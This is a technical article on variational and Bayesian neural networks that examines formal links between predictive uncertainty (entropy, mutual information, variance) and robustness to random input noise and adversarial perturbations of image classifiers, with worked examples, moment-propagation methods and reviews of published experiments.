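# Formal links between predictive uncertainty and robustness to noise in variational neural networks

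## What the uncertainty of a variational network measures and what robustness means

A variational neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights or hidden variables, rather than single values. Sampling from that distribution gives a collection of slightly different networks, and the spread of their predictions at a given input is used as a measure of uncertainty. Robustness, a different property, is how little a prediction changes when something alters the input, such as noise in a camera sensor or an adversary looking for the most damaging change. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) attacked such networks properly in *Attacking Bayes* and found that inputs built to fool them do not stand out by their high uncertainty, although early work had hoped they would. Proving a connection between uncertainty and robustness requires formal definitions of both.

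### Distributions over weights

Write $w$ for all the weights of a network and $D$ for the training data. The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior $p(w)$, which states how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid w)\,p(w).$$

The result is the posterior, and a network with a posterior over its weights, exact or approximate, is a Bayesian neural network (BNN). Its prediction at an input $x$ is the average of the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

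$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

This average is the posterior predictive mean. The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so practitioners approximate it by sampling weight settings and averaging the network's outputs. The main difficulty is sampling the weights from the posterior.

Variational inference gives up on the exact posterior. It chooses a simple family of distributions and looks for the member $q(w)$ closest to the posterior, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The posterior is unknown, but this turns out not to matter. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, start from the divergence and substitute Bayes' rule, which gives

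$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=\log p(D)-\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)\Big\}.$$

Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, minimising the left side is the same as maximising the expression in braces, the variational objective. Its expected log-likelihood is higher when $q$ favours weights that fit the data, and its KL term keeps $q$ near the prior. The usual choice for $q$ is a mean-field Gaussian, which gives every weight an independent normal distribution. Blundell and colleagues sample from it by drawing standard normal noise $\epsilon$ and setting $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, so that ordinary backpropagation can adjust both the means $\mu$ and the standard deviations $\sigma$. The mean-field Gaussian has twice as many parameters as a network with fixed weights. It also restricts $q$ to a single peak and independent weights, so a theorem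 about the exact posterior need not hold for $q$.

Dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero, is a less computationally intensive alternative. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that dropout training amounts to variational inference where samples from $q$ are weight matrices with randomly zeroed columns. The model whose posterior it approximates is a deep Gaussian process, a distribution over functions. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, continues the random zeroing after training. It runs the network $T$ times on the same input and uses the mean of the outputs as the prediction. For regression, the predictive variance is the variance of the outputs plus a constant for noise in the data.

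Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the reference for all these approximations. It simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and, if run for long enough, yields samples from the exact posterior. One sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, so Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, spread the computation over 512 specialised processors. They then compared the result with methods that need less computation. Deep ensembles, which are collections of ordinary networks trained from different starting points, came closer to the HMC predictions than standard variational inference did. This makes it harder to argue that a property of the true posterior carries over to a mean-field one.

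### Distributions over hidden variables

Some variational networks keep their weights fixed and make their hidden representation random. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational auto-encoder, in which an encoder network maps each input $x$ to a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over a hidden code $z$, and a decoder reconstructs the input from a sample of $z$. The objective is again an expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from $q(z\mid x)$ to a prior on $z$. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) built a similar network whose decoder predicts the label instead. A factor $\beta$ in front of the KL term limits how much information about the input can reach the code. At test time they averaged over 12 samples of $z$. They also reported better resistance to adversarial inputs. Their intuition was that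 a small, idiosyncratic change to an image is hard to transmit through a noisy code.

Blundell and colleagues describe uncertainty in the hidden units as uncertainty about a particular observation, and uncertainty in the weights as uncertainty about which network is appropriate. More data will typically narrow the weight distribution $q(w)$. The width of the hidden-unit distribution $q(z\mid x)$ depends heavily on $\beta$, and Alemi and colleagues saw it shrink towards zero as $\beta$ did. A theorem with a premise about "the variance of the network" therefore has to specify which of these variances it uses.

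### Splitting the uncertainty

A weather forecaster may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or may guess 20 percent from too few observations. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses this example to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which the model represents as chance in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and which more data can reduce. In a BNN, epistemic uncertainty appears as differences between the predictions of sampled networks.

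Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give two ways to compute the split. For variances it is the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\mathrm{Var}_{q}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,w]\big)+\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,w)\big].$$

The left side is the predictive variance. The right side is the sum of the variance of the networks' mean predictions (epistemic) and the average noise that the individual networks predict (aleatoric). When a model has hidden variables as well as random weights, Depeweg and colleagues count the randomness of the hidden variables as aleatoric.

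For classification the usual measure is entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, in bits. It is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one. The corresponding identity is

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_q[p(y\mid x,w)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[H(p(y\mid x,w))\big]+I(y;w\mid x).$$

Total entropy equals expected entropy plus the mutual information $I$ between the label and the weights, which is how much one expects to learn about the weights from seeing the label at $x$.

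Suppose we sample two networks, and for some photograph one assigns probability 0.9 to "cat" and the other 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each network alone has entropy $-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.469$ bits, and the mutual information is the remaining 0.531 bits. If both networks output 0.5 for another photograph, the total entropy is again 1 bit, but each network alone also has entropy 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.

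| Outputs of the two networks | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A system that rejects inputs with high total entropy treats the two photographs alike, while one that rejects inputs with high mutual information rejects the disputed photograph but accepts the ambiguous one.

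The split is less clean than the identity suggests. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the aleatoric term averages over the model's current beliefs, so any error in those beliefs contaminates it. The regression formula in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) is an example. It divides predictive variance into a weight part and a noise part, and the noise part grows when uncertainty in the weights makes the noise level more uncertain. Wimmer and colleagues also object to mutual information because it is only about 0.28 bits under complete ignorance, when every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, but a full bit when the model is sure the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1.

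Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), go further and say that mutual information only estimates how much entropy unlimited data would remove, sometimes very poorly. They derive the measure of uncertainty from the decision at stake, so squared error leads to variance and logarithmic loss to entropy. The debate continues, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes another scheme, with an explicit bias term that compares the model with the outside world. Variance and mutual information are well-defined functions of $q$ and the network whatever they are called, so results about them can still be proved, but the debate limits what those results mean.

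*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) stresses that mutual information requires random weights. A network with fixed weights therefore has zero mutual information at every input, however fragile it is. So low epistemic uncertainty cannot imply robustness on its own, and every valid theorem linking the two needs a further assumption that relates the spread of $q$ to the shape of the function.

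### Robustness

Let $f(x,w)$ be the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to class 1, let $\bar f(x)=\mathbb{E}_q[f(x,w)]$ be the posterior predictive mean, and let $\delta$ be a perturbation added to $x$.

Random input noise is a perturbation $\delta$ drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the model, such as a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. Statements about this noise concern averages or probabilities. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a typical measure, which suggests an upper bound, with high probability, on a network's mean squared error over a data set at a given level of perturbation.

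An adversarial perturbation is the most harmful $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$, and the attacker may use full knowledge of the model to find it. Size is measured by a norm, so a robustness radius can be interpreted only if its norm is stated. The L2 norm is the length $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change $\max_i|\delta_i|$. An L∞ limit of $\varepsilon$ allows all $d$ pixels of an image to change by $\varepsilon$ at once, which gives an L2 norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For the 28-by-28 images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this is $28\varepsilon$.

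The input gradient $\nabla_x f$ measures sensitivity to very small changes, because then $f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\nabla_x f\cdot\delta$. To first order, an attacker can change the output by up to $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x f\|_2$ with a perturbation of L2 norm $\varepsilon$, or by up to $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x f\|_1$ with one of L∞ norm $\varepsilon$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ input dimensions has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, but it changes the output by only about $\sigma\|\nabla_x f\|_2$ because nearly all of it is orthogonal to the gradient. An adversarial perturbation of the same length changes the output about $\sqrt d$ times as much, which is 28 times for an MNIST image. Tolerance of heavy random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to worst-case perturbations.

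A gradient describes a function's slope at a single point, so it can be zero at $x$ even if the function drops steeply nearby. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ over a region accounts for such drops. It is the smallest $L$ such that $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\|x-x'\|$ for every pair of points in the region. It also gives the simplest certificate, which is a proved bound that holds for every perturbation in a stated set. If $f(x)=0.9$ and $L=2$ around $x$, no perturbation shorter than 0.2 can lower the output to 0.5 and change the label. A failed attack does not prove that no such perturbation exists.

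### Three claims a link can make

Let $U(x)$ be the chosen measure of uncertainty, $\tau$ a threshold for calling it low, $y$ the true label and $\hat y(x)$ the label that $\bar f$ predicts. Published links between uncertainty and robustness assert one of three things. The stability claim is that low uncertainty at an input keeps the prediction from changing much nearby:

$$U(x)\le\tau\;\Rightarrow\;|\bar f(x+\delta)-\bar f(x)|\le\kappa\quad\text{for all }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon.$$

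The detection claim allows the prediction to go wrong, so long as the uncertainty rises when it does. For an input with $U(x)\le\tau$ and $\hat y(x)=y$,

$$\hat y(x+\delta)\ne y\;\Rightarrow\;U(x+\delta)>\tau\quad\text{for all }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The averaging claim compares the posterior predictive mean with the single networks behind it. With $S(g)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|$ as the sensitivity of a function $g$ at $x$,

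$$S(\bar f)\le c\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[S(f(\cdot,w))\big]\quad\text{for some }c<1.$$

The condition $c<1$ is essential because with $c=1$ the inequality holds for every distribution over weights, by the triangle inequality, and so expresses no property of the posterior. The $c=1$ inequality also does not carry over from probabilities to labels. The earlier networks with outputs 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, where an arbitrarily small perturbation can change the averaged label without changing either network's own label.

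Detection comes closest to the definition of an adversarial example in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018), which proves that certain idealised BNNs have none. The paper defines an adversarial example as a pair of nearby inputs that the model confidently assigns to different classes. Detection is also vulnerable in a way that stability is not, because it depends on $U$ at the perturbed input, and *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that small perturbations can shift a variational network's uncertainty too.

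Three toy models show that none of the three claims implies another. Each model has two equally likely networks, $U$ is mutual information, $\tau$ is 0.5 bits, $\kappa$ is 0.05 and the true label is class 1.

Two identical networks can output 0.51 at $x$ and reach a minimum of 0.49 within the allowed radius. The prediction changes by at most 0.02, so stability holds. But at 0.49 the label changes to the wrong one while the mutual information remains zero, so detection fails. Averaging the networks does not help because they are identical.

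In the next example, both networks output 0.9 at $x$. As the perturbation grows, one output stays at 0.9 and the other falls to 0. The averaged label becomes wrong only after the second output drops below 0.1, and by then the mutual information exceeds 0.53 bits, so detection holds. Stability fails because the average falls from 0.9 to 0.45 even though the uncertainty at $x$ was zero. Averaging does not reduce the change, since the separate outputs move by 0 and 0.9, which is also 0.45 on average.

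Suppose the input has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, $x$ is the origin, and perturbations have L2 norm at most 1. One network outputs $0.6-0.32u+0.24v$ and the other outputs $0.6-0.32u-0.24v$. Each network's gradient has length 0.40, and the gradient of their mean has length 0.32, so averaging reduces the sensitivity by a fifth. But the networks agree everywhere on the $u$ axis, where their output falls from 0.6 at the origin to 0.28 at $u=1$. The label changes between these two points while the mutual information is zero at both, so the prediction is not stable and the mutual information does not reveal the change.

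One exception is when $\bar f(x)$ lies more than $\kappa$ away from 0.5 at every low-uncertainty input, because stability then leaves no wrong labels to detect. A stability proof is therefore more useful if it states its margin.

### What to fix before proving anything

The sentence "inputs with low uncertainty are robust with probability 99 percent" could mean many different things, depending on four choices.

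Uncertainty can be measured in different ways. Feng and colleagues base rejection on total entropy, while Gal and Smith use mutual information in their argument. The ambiguous photograph above has a total entropy of 1 bit but zero mutual information. In a network with hidden variables, the variance over $z$ is another possible measure.

Then there is the perturbation set: a norm and a radius for an adversary, or a distribution and its scale for noise.

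It is easy to overlook which predictor a theorem concerns. It may be one sampled network, a network that draws fresh weights for every query, or the exact average $\bar f$. A deployed system that averages a handful of draws uses none of these. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, it takes about 1,060 independent draws to bring the sample average within 0.05 of $\bar f$ at one fixed input with 99 percent probability. An attack should also match the predictor. Feng and colleagues note that the recognised target for attacks on a stochastic classifier is the loss of the expected prediction.

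The last choice is whether the 99 percent is taken over draws of the weights, the noise, or test inputs from the data distribution. When the weights are random and an adversary chooses the perturbation $\delta$, it also matters whether the adversary chooses before or after the weights are drawn. If there are 100 equally likely networks and 100 allowed perturbations, and each perturbation fools exactly one network, a different one each time, then 99 percent of the networks give the right answer under any given perturbation. But each network has a perturbation that fools it, so an attacker who sees the weights before choosing $\delta$ always succeeds.

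## Calculating how random input noise changes a prediction and its variance

Random input noise is the easiest perturbation to analyse because it has a fixed distribution over which one can average the network's output. For small Gaussian noise, this average depends on a few derivatives of the network. The calculation also separates two effects of the noise, which shifts the mean prediction and moves the input to points where the sampled networks agree more or less than before. Only the second effect appears in the epistemic uncertainty.

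### The variance expansion

Let $f(x,w)$ be a single output of the network with weights $w$, and let $\delta$ be Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ in every input coordinate, independent of $w$. The output $f(x+\delta,w)$ then has two sources of randomness, which the law of total variance separates:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x+\delta,w)\big)=\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}_\delta[f(x+\delta,w)]\big)+\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}_\delta(f(x+\delta,w))\big].$$

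Each inner term concerns one network with fixed weights, so a Taylor expansion around $x$ is enough. The linear term $\nabla f\cdot\delta$ averages to zero, since $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely. In the quadratic term only the squares $\delta_i^2$ survive the averaging, each with mean $s^2$. They leave the sum of the second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$, which is the input Laplacian $\Delta f$. So, to leading order,

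$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[f(x+\delta,w)]\approx f+\tfrac{s^2}{2}\Delta f,\qquad \mathrm{Var}_\delta(f(x+\delta,w))\approx s^2\|\nabla f\|^2.$$

*DnNP* (2026), a paper on models with noisy inputs, proves both formulas for one fixed function whose second derivatives are Lipschitz. Substituting them into the first equation gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x+\delta,w)\big)=\mathrm{Var}_w f+s^2\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\|\nabla f\|^2+\mathrm{Cov}_w(f,\Delta f)\Big)+O(s^4).$$

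The covariance comes from the cross term in the variance of $f+\tfrac{s^2}{2}\Delta f$. The $O(s^4)$ error bound requires $f$ to have four derivatives in $x$ whose sizes have finite second moments over the weights. If the second derivatives are only Lipschitz, the error can be of order $s^3$.

Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,a)$, meet neither condition. Take $f=\max(0,x-b)$ with a standard normal $b$. At $x=0$ the exact variance is $0.341(1+s^2)$. Setting $\Delta f=0$, on the grounds that each sampled function is straight except at its kink, gives $0.341+0.5s^2$ instead. The results differ because averaging over the random kinks produces a curved function, even though each sampled function has no curvature away from its kink.

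The squared gradient also splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\|\nabla f\|^2=\|\nabla\bar f\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}_w(\nabla f).$$

The first part is the sensitivity of the mean prediction $\bar f$, and the second is the disagreement between sampled networks about the slope. A deployed system receives one noisy input and computes the variance over weights at that input. Averaged over the noise, the system reports

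$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\mathrm{Var}_w f(x+\delta,w)\big]=\mathrm{Var}_w f+s^2\Big(\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}_w(\nabla f)+\mathrm{Cov}_w(f,\Delta f)\Big)+O(s^4).$$

The average reported variance does not include the term $s^2\|\nabla\bar f\|^2$, which is the variance that input noise causes in the mean prediction. Sampling weights at a single input cannot reveal this term. The covariance term can also be negative, in which case noise may lower the average uncertainty. For $f=w\cos x$ at $x=0$, noise lowers the average reported variance from $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ to about $(1-s^2)\mathrm{Var}(w)$.

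### A linear model with the wrong warning

Let $f=w\cdot x$ with two features and $w\sim N(m,\Sigma)$, where $m=(2,0)$, $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(0.01,1)$ and the input is $x=(1,0)$. A linear function has no curvature, so the expansion is exact:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x+\delta,w)\big)=x^\top\Sigma x+s^2\big(\|m\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\big)=0.01+s^2(4+1.01).$$

With $s=0.1$, the total variance is 0.0601. Of this, 0.0201 is the variance over weights, averaged over the noisy inputs, and the other 0.04 comes from the noise shifting the mean prediction.

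Individual perturbations make the problem clearer.

| Perturbation | Mean prediction | Variance over weights |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0.5) | 2 | 0.26 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.0025 |

The first perturbation raises the variance 26-fold without changing the mean prediction, while the second halves the prediction and cuts the variance to a quarter. A system that rejects inputs when the predictive variance is above 0.05 would reject the harmless perturbation and accept the harmful one.

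One might suspect an unlucky choice of $m$ and $\Sigma$, but Bayesian linear regression produces exactly this posterior. Suppose the labels $y$ have noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior is $N(0,\tau^2I)$. The logarithm of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{\|y-Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. The labels multiply $w$ only in the linear term. They therefore shift the centre of the Gaussian but do not affect its width:

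$$\Sigma=\Big(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\frac{I}{\tau^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad m=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Sigma X^\top y.$$

With $\sigma^2=\tau^2=1$ and 99 training points, all at $(1,0)$ and with an average label of about 2.02, the posterior is the one in the example. Multiplying every label by ten changes the mean to $(20,0)$. The perturbation $(-0.5,0)$ then changes the prediction by 10 instead of 1, but every variance in the table stays the same. So no function of $x$ and $\Sigma$ alone can bound the sensitivity of this model.

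The posterior is Gaussian with independent weights, so a mean-field $q$ can match it exactly, and approximation error is not the cause either. If the model also learns the noise level, labels can affect $\Sigma$ through a common scale factor, but points close to a steep line still produce a large $m$ and a small $\Sigma$. A stability theorem needs a further assumption, which could be a limit on the mean function or a condition that ties changes in the weights to changes in the input.

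### Propagating moments layer by layer

The output variance of a deep network rarely has a closed form. Sampling many noisy inputs and weights gives an estimate, but requires one network evaluation per sample. Moment propagation replaces the samples with a mean vector and a covariance matrix, which it updates at each layer.

The linear part of a layer is straightforward. Let $h$ be the incoming activations and $a_i=\sum_jW_{ij}h_j+b_i$ the result. If the weights are independent of each other and of $h$, the formula that Wu and colleagues use in deterministic variational inference reduces to

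$$\mathrm{Var}(a_i)=\sum_j\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathrm{Var}(W_{ij})+\sum_{j,k}\mathbb{E}[W_{ij}]\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_j,h_k)\,\mathbb{E}[W_{ik}]+\mathrm{Var}(b_i).$$

The first sum is the uncertainty that this layer's weights add, and the second is the uncertainty that comes from earlier layers. Wu and colleagues start from a fixed input, but we can include input noise by starting from a random input with mean $x$ and covariance $s^2I$. For the two-feature model, the formula again gives $0.01+5.01s^2$.

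The activation function is harder. Wu and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem: each $a_i$ sums many weakly correlated terms, so it should be roughly Gaussian. If $a$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean after a ReLU is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,a)]=\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The covariances between units need a further approximation. On a small regression network with two hidden layers of 128 units, the resulting output distributions closely matched those from 20,000 weight samples. A layer of width $d$ costs on the order of $d^3$ operations, and in practice Wu and colleagues found the running time similar to that of 300 samples. The word "robust" in their title refers to training that needs less careful tuning, not to noisy inputs.

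*Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (Carannante, Dera and colleagues, 2021) uses sampling only at the activation functions. The method draws samples from the current Gaussian, passes them through the activation and computes a new mean and covariance. This works for any activation function, but the number of samples has to grow with the size of the layer. The paper used 1,000 samples for a layer whose feature maps have 576 entries.

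Their last step uses a linear approximation of the softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities. This approximation can be badly wrong. For one attacked image of a 2, the network gave the digit 3 a probability of 0.82, and the calculated variance of that probability was about 6.8. A quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so the figure is not a valid variance, though it may still be useful as a warning.

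Stable distribution propagation, from Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, keeps the weights fixed and makes only the input random. It replaces each activation function by its local slope, so the covariance of the outputs is

$$\Sigma_y=J\,\Sigma_x\,J^\top,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For a single output and $\Sigma_x=s^2I$ this is $s^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, the noise term of the variance expansion for one network. The predicted mean is the ordinary output, so the method also works on networks that someone has already trained.

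Petersen and colleagues prove that, for one ReLU with Gaussian input, the linear approximation gives the Gaussian closest to the true output distribution in total variation, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. The mean and variance of that Gaussian can still be wrong. If the input has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, the ReLU's output has mean 0.083 and variance 0.068, but the linear approximation sets both to zero.

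| Method | What is random | Treatment of the activation function | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic variational inference | weights, optionally the input | Gaussian moment formulas | strongly correlated or few hidden units |
| Ensemble density propagation | weights | fresh samples at each activation | too few samples; a linearised softmax |
| Stable distribution propagation | input | local slope | noise large enough to cross kinks |

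Storing a covariance matrix for every layer takes a lot of memory, so many implementations keep only the variances. Suppose 100 units all carry the same noise with variance $s^2$ and the next layer averages them. The average has variance $s^2$, but a method that treats the units as independent gives $s^2/100$.

Petersen and colleagues measured how much covariances matter in a network with four ReLU layers, trained to classify iris flowers from four measurements. They estimated the true spread of the outputs by sampling. With input noise of standard deviation 0.1, the methods without covariances predicted only 1 to 4 percent of this spread. With covariances, both stable distribution propagation and the formulas of Wu and colleagues came within 1 percent of it. At a standard deviation of 1,000, stable distribution propagation overestimated the spread by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9, and the formulas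 of Wu and colleagues underestimated it by a similar factor.

Wu and colleagues reported that a version without covariances kept most of its test performance in regression. This is compatible with the fifty-fold underestimate of the output spread, because a network trained with a crude variance formula may learn to compensate for it, and good test performance does not require an accurate response to input noise. For a claim about robustness, however, the underestimate is dangerous because it makes the network look more robust than it is.

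### Experiments with noisy and attacked images

Jin, Dundar and Culurciello (2015), in *Robust Convolutional Neural Networks under Adversarial Noise*, propagated moments to make an image classifier more robust. They gave every pixel the same Gaussian variance and passed means and variances through the network, whose weights were fixed. They tested it with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient in every pixel. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy under attack rose from 72.3 to 78.1 percent, and accuracy on clean images fell from 90.1 to 88.9 percent. Training on attacked images gave a larger gain, to 82.1 percent under attack. Jin and colleagues also chose a different input variance for each attack strength, which a defender could do only by knowing the attack.

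Carannante and colleagues trained networks that have random weights and propagate moments, then tested them on MNIST digits with Gaussian noise and with the same single-step attack, aimed at making each network output "3". In the table of test accuracies, "linearised" is an earlier method that propagates moments using local slopes, and "sampled" is the method of Blundell and colleagues, which draws one set of weights at a time.

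| Perturbation | Ensemble | Linearised | Sampled | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | 95% | 94% | 86% | 79% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.2 | 86% | 85% | 76% | 70% |
| attack, level 0.1 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 58% |
| attack, level 0.2 | 83% | 81% | 45% | 14% |

The ensemble and linearised results are nearly the same, so the choice between sampling and local slopes mattered little here. Both methods did far better than the sampled network, which also has a variational posterior. Carannante and colleagues attribute the difference to training, where the propagated variances lead the optimiser towards less sensitive weights. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment measures only accuracy, not whether inputs with low variance were more robust than those with high variance. A single-step attack is also a weak test.

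Petersen and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a stronger attack that takes many small steps, and let it change each pixel by at most 16/255 of the full range. MNIST networks trained with propagated covariances kept 85 percent accuracy, compared with 14 percent after standard training. The researchers attacked their own networks with two loss functions and reported results for the more damaging one. They caution that vanishing gradients can occur in their models, which can make such an attack fail even if the network isn't robust. They also caution that methods designed for adversarial robustness do better.

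### The cost of ignoring input noise

*DnNP* concerns neural processes, which are networks trained on many small data sets so that they can make predictions for a new one from a few example points. A hidden variable $z$ represents what remains unknown about the new function. The paper adds the true input as a second hidden variable, because a sensor delivers only a noisy measurement $x$ of it. The ideal prediction for given $x$ and $z$ then has variance

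$$v=\sigma_y^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(f(X,z)\mid x\big),$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the noise in the output and $X$ is the true input, still uncertain after the measurement.

A model that takes the measurement at face value and keeps its output variance fixed at $\sigma_y^2$ cannot match this, whatever mean it predicts. Its KL divergence from the ideal prediction is at least

$$\frac12\Big(\frac{v}{\sigma_y^2}-1-\log\frac{v}{\sigma_y^2}\Big).$$

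The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. If the true input has remaining variance $\tau^2$ in each coordinate and $\tau$ is small, the bound is approximately $\tau^4\|\nabla f\|^4/(4\sigma_y^4)$. For a linear function with slope 2 and $\tau=0.1$, the bound is a negligible 0.0004 when $\sigma_y=1$. When $\sigma_y=0.2$, the bound is 0.153, and the small-noise formula overstates it at 0.25 because the input noise contributes as much variance as the output noise.

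This penalty applies only when the output variance is fixed. A model that can raise its variance to $v$ avoids it, even without an explicit representation of the true input. The formula for $v$ also links uncertainty to sensitivity. A model that correctly computes the effect of input noise has a variance of about $\sigma_y^2+\tau^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, so a low variance implies a small gradient. The two-feature example does not contradict this, because the gradient term comes from input noise rather than from disagreement between sampled weights.

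In experiments with 34 air-quality sensors in Brookline, Massachusetts, modelling the noise in temperature and humidity readings cut the prediction error by up to 30 percent. The results on MNIST are harder to interpret. Each model completed a digit from 100 pixels with slightly wrong coordinates, and a classifier then labelled the result. The ordinary neural process scored 0.706 with exact coordinates but only 0.205 when the average shift was a fiftieth of a pixel, and its score barely changed as the noise grew a hundredfold. A shift that small should hardly affect the picture, so something other than input noise probably lowered the ordinary neural process's score.

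### An upper bound from the size of the layers

The methods so far approximate the output variance. Zhang, Liu and Kang (2022), in *Density Regression and Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Noise Neural Networks*, prove an upper bound for networks that add independent Gaussian noise before and after every activation function. Let $d_l$ be the spectral norm of layer $l$, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and let $C$ be the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, which is 1 for a ReLU. Write $e_l$ for the difference between the noisy network and the same network without noise after layer $l$. New noise has mean zero and is independent of everything earlier, so the mean squares add:

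$$\mathbb{E}\|e_l\|^2\le C^2d_l^2\,\mathbb{E}\|e_{l-1}\|^2+n_l.$$

Here $n_l$ is the total variance of the noise added before the activation in layer $l$, plus $d_l^2$ times the total variance of the noise added after the previous activation. Applying the inequality layer by layer gives their theorem. For fixed weights, with $g$ the noiseless output and $L$ the last layer,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,w)+\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,w]-g(x,w)\big)^2\le\sum_{l=0}^{L}n_l\prod_{l'=l+1}^{L}C^2d_{l'}^2.$$

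The bound therefore limits the shift of the mean as well as the variance. It grows quickly with depth when the spectral norms exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues give a simplified version for common activation functions. For a network with at most 50 units per layer, $L=4$ and spectral norms up to 2, the simplified bound is 257,000 times the sum of the largest noise variances before and after activation.

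Small layer norms and little noise guarantee a small variance, but the variance can also be small when the norms are large. For example, a network with no internal noise has zero variance for given weights, however steep it is. To use the bound for robustness, one has to check the norms themselves.

The same recursion covers input noise if we treat it as noise added just before the first layer. For a linear model with $d$ inputs, the bound is $d\,s^2\|w\|^2$, while the true variance is $s^2\|w\|^2$. With 784 inputs, the bound is 784 times too large because the spectral norm measures the effect of noise that points entirely in the most sensitive direction, which an adversary can produce but random noise almost never does.

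### Why surviving noise does not imply surviving an adversary

For a linear model $f=w\cdot x$ on MNIST images, the worst-case perturbation changes the output exactly 28 times as much as a random perturbation of equal length, if the random change is measured by its root mean square. The squares of the 784 coordinates of a random unit vector sum to 1 and by symmetry have equal means, so its component along $w$ has mean square 1/784, and $\sqrt{784}=28$. Trying more random directions hardly helps, because the probability that a random direction produces at least a fraction $t$ of the worst-case change is at most $e^{-dt^2/2}$, a standard bound for high-dimensional spheres. For half the worst-case change and $d=784$, this probability is below $10^{-42}$.

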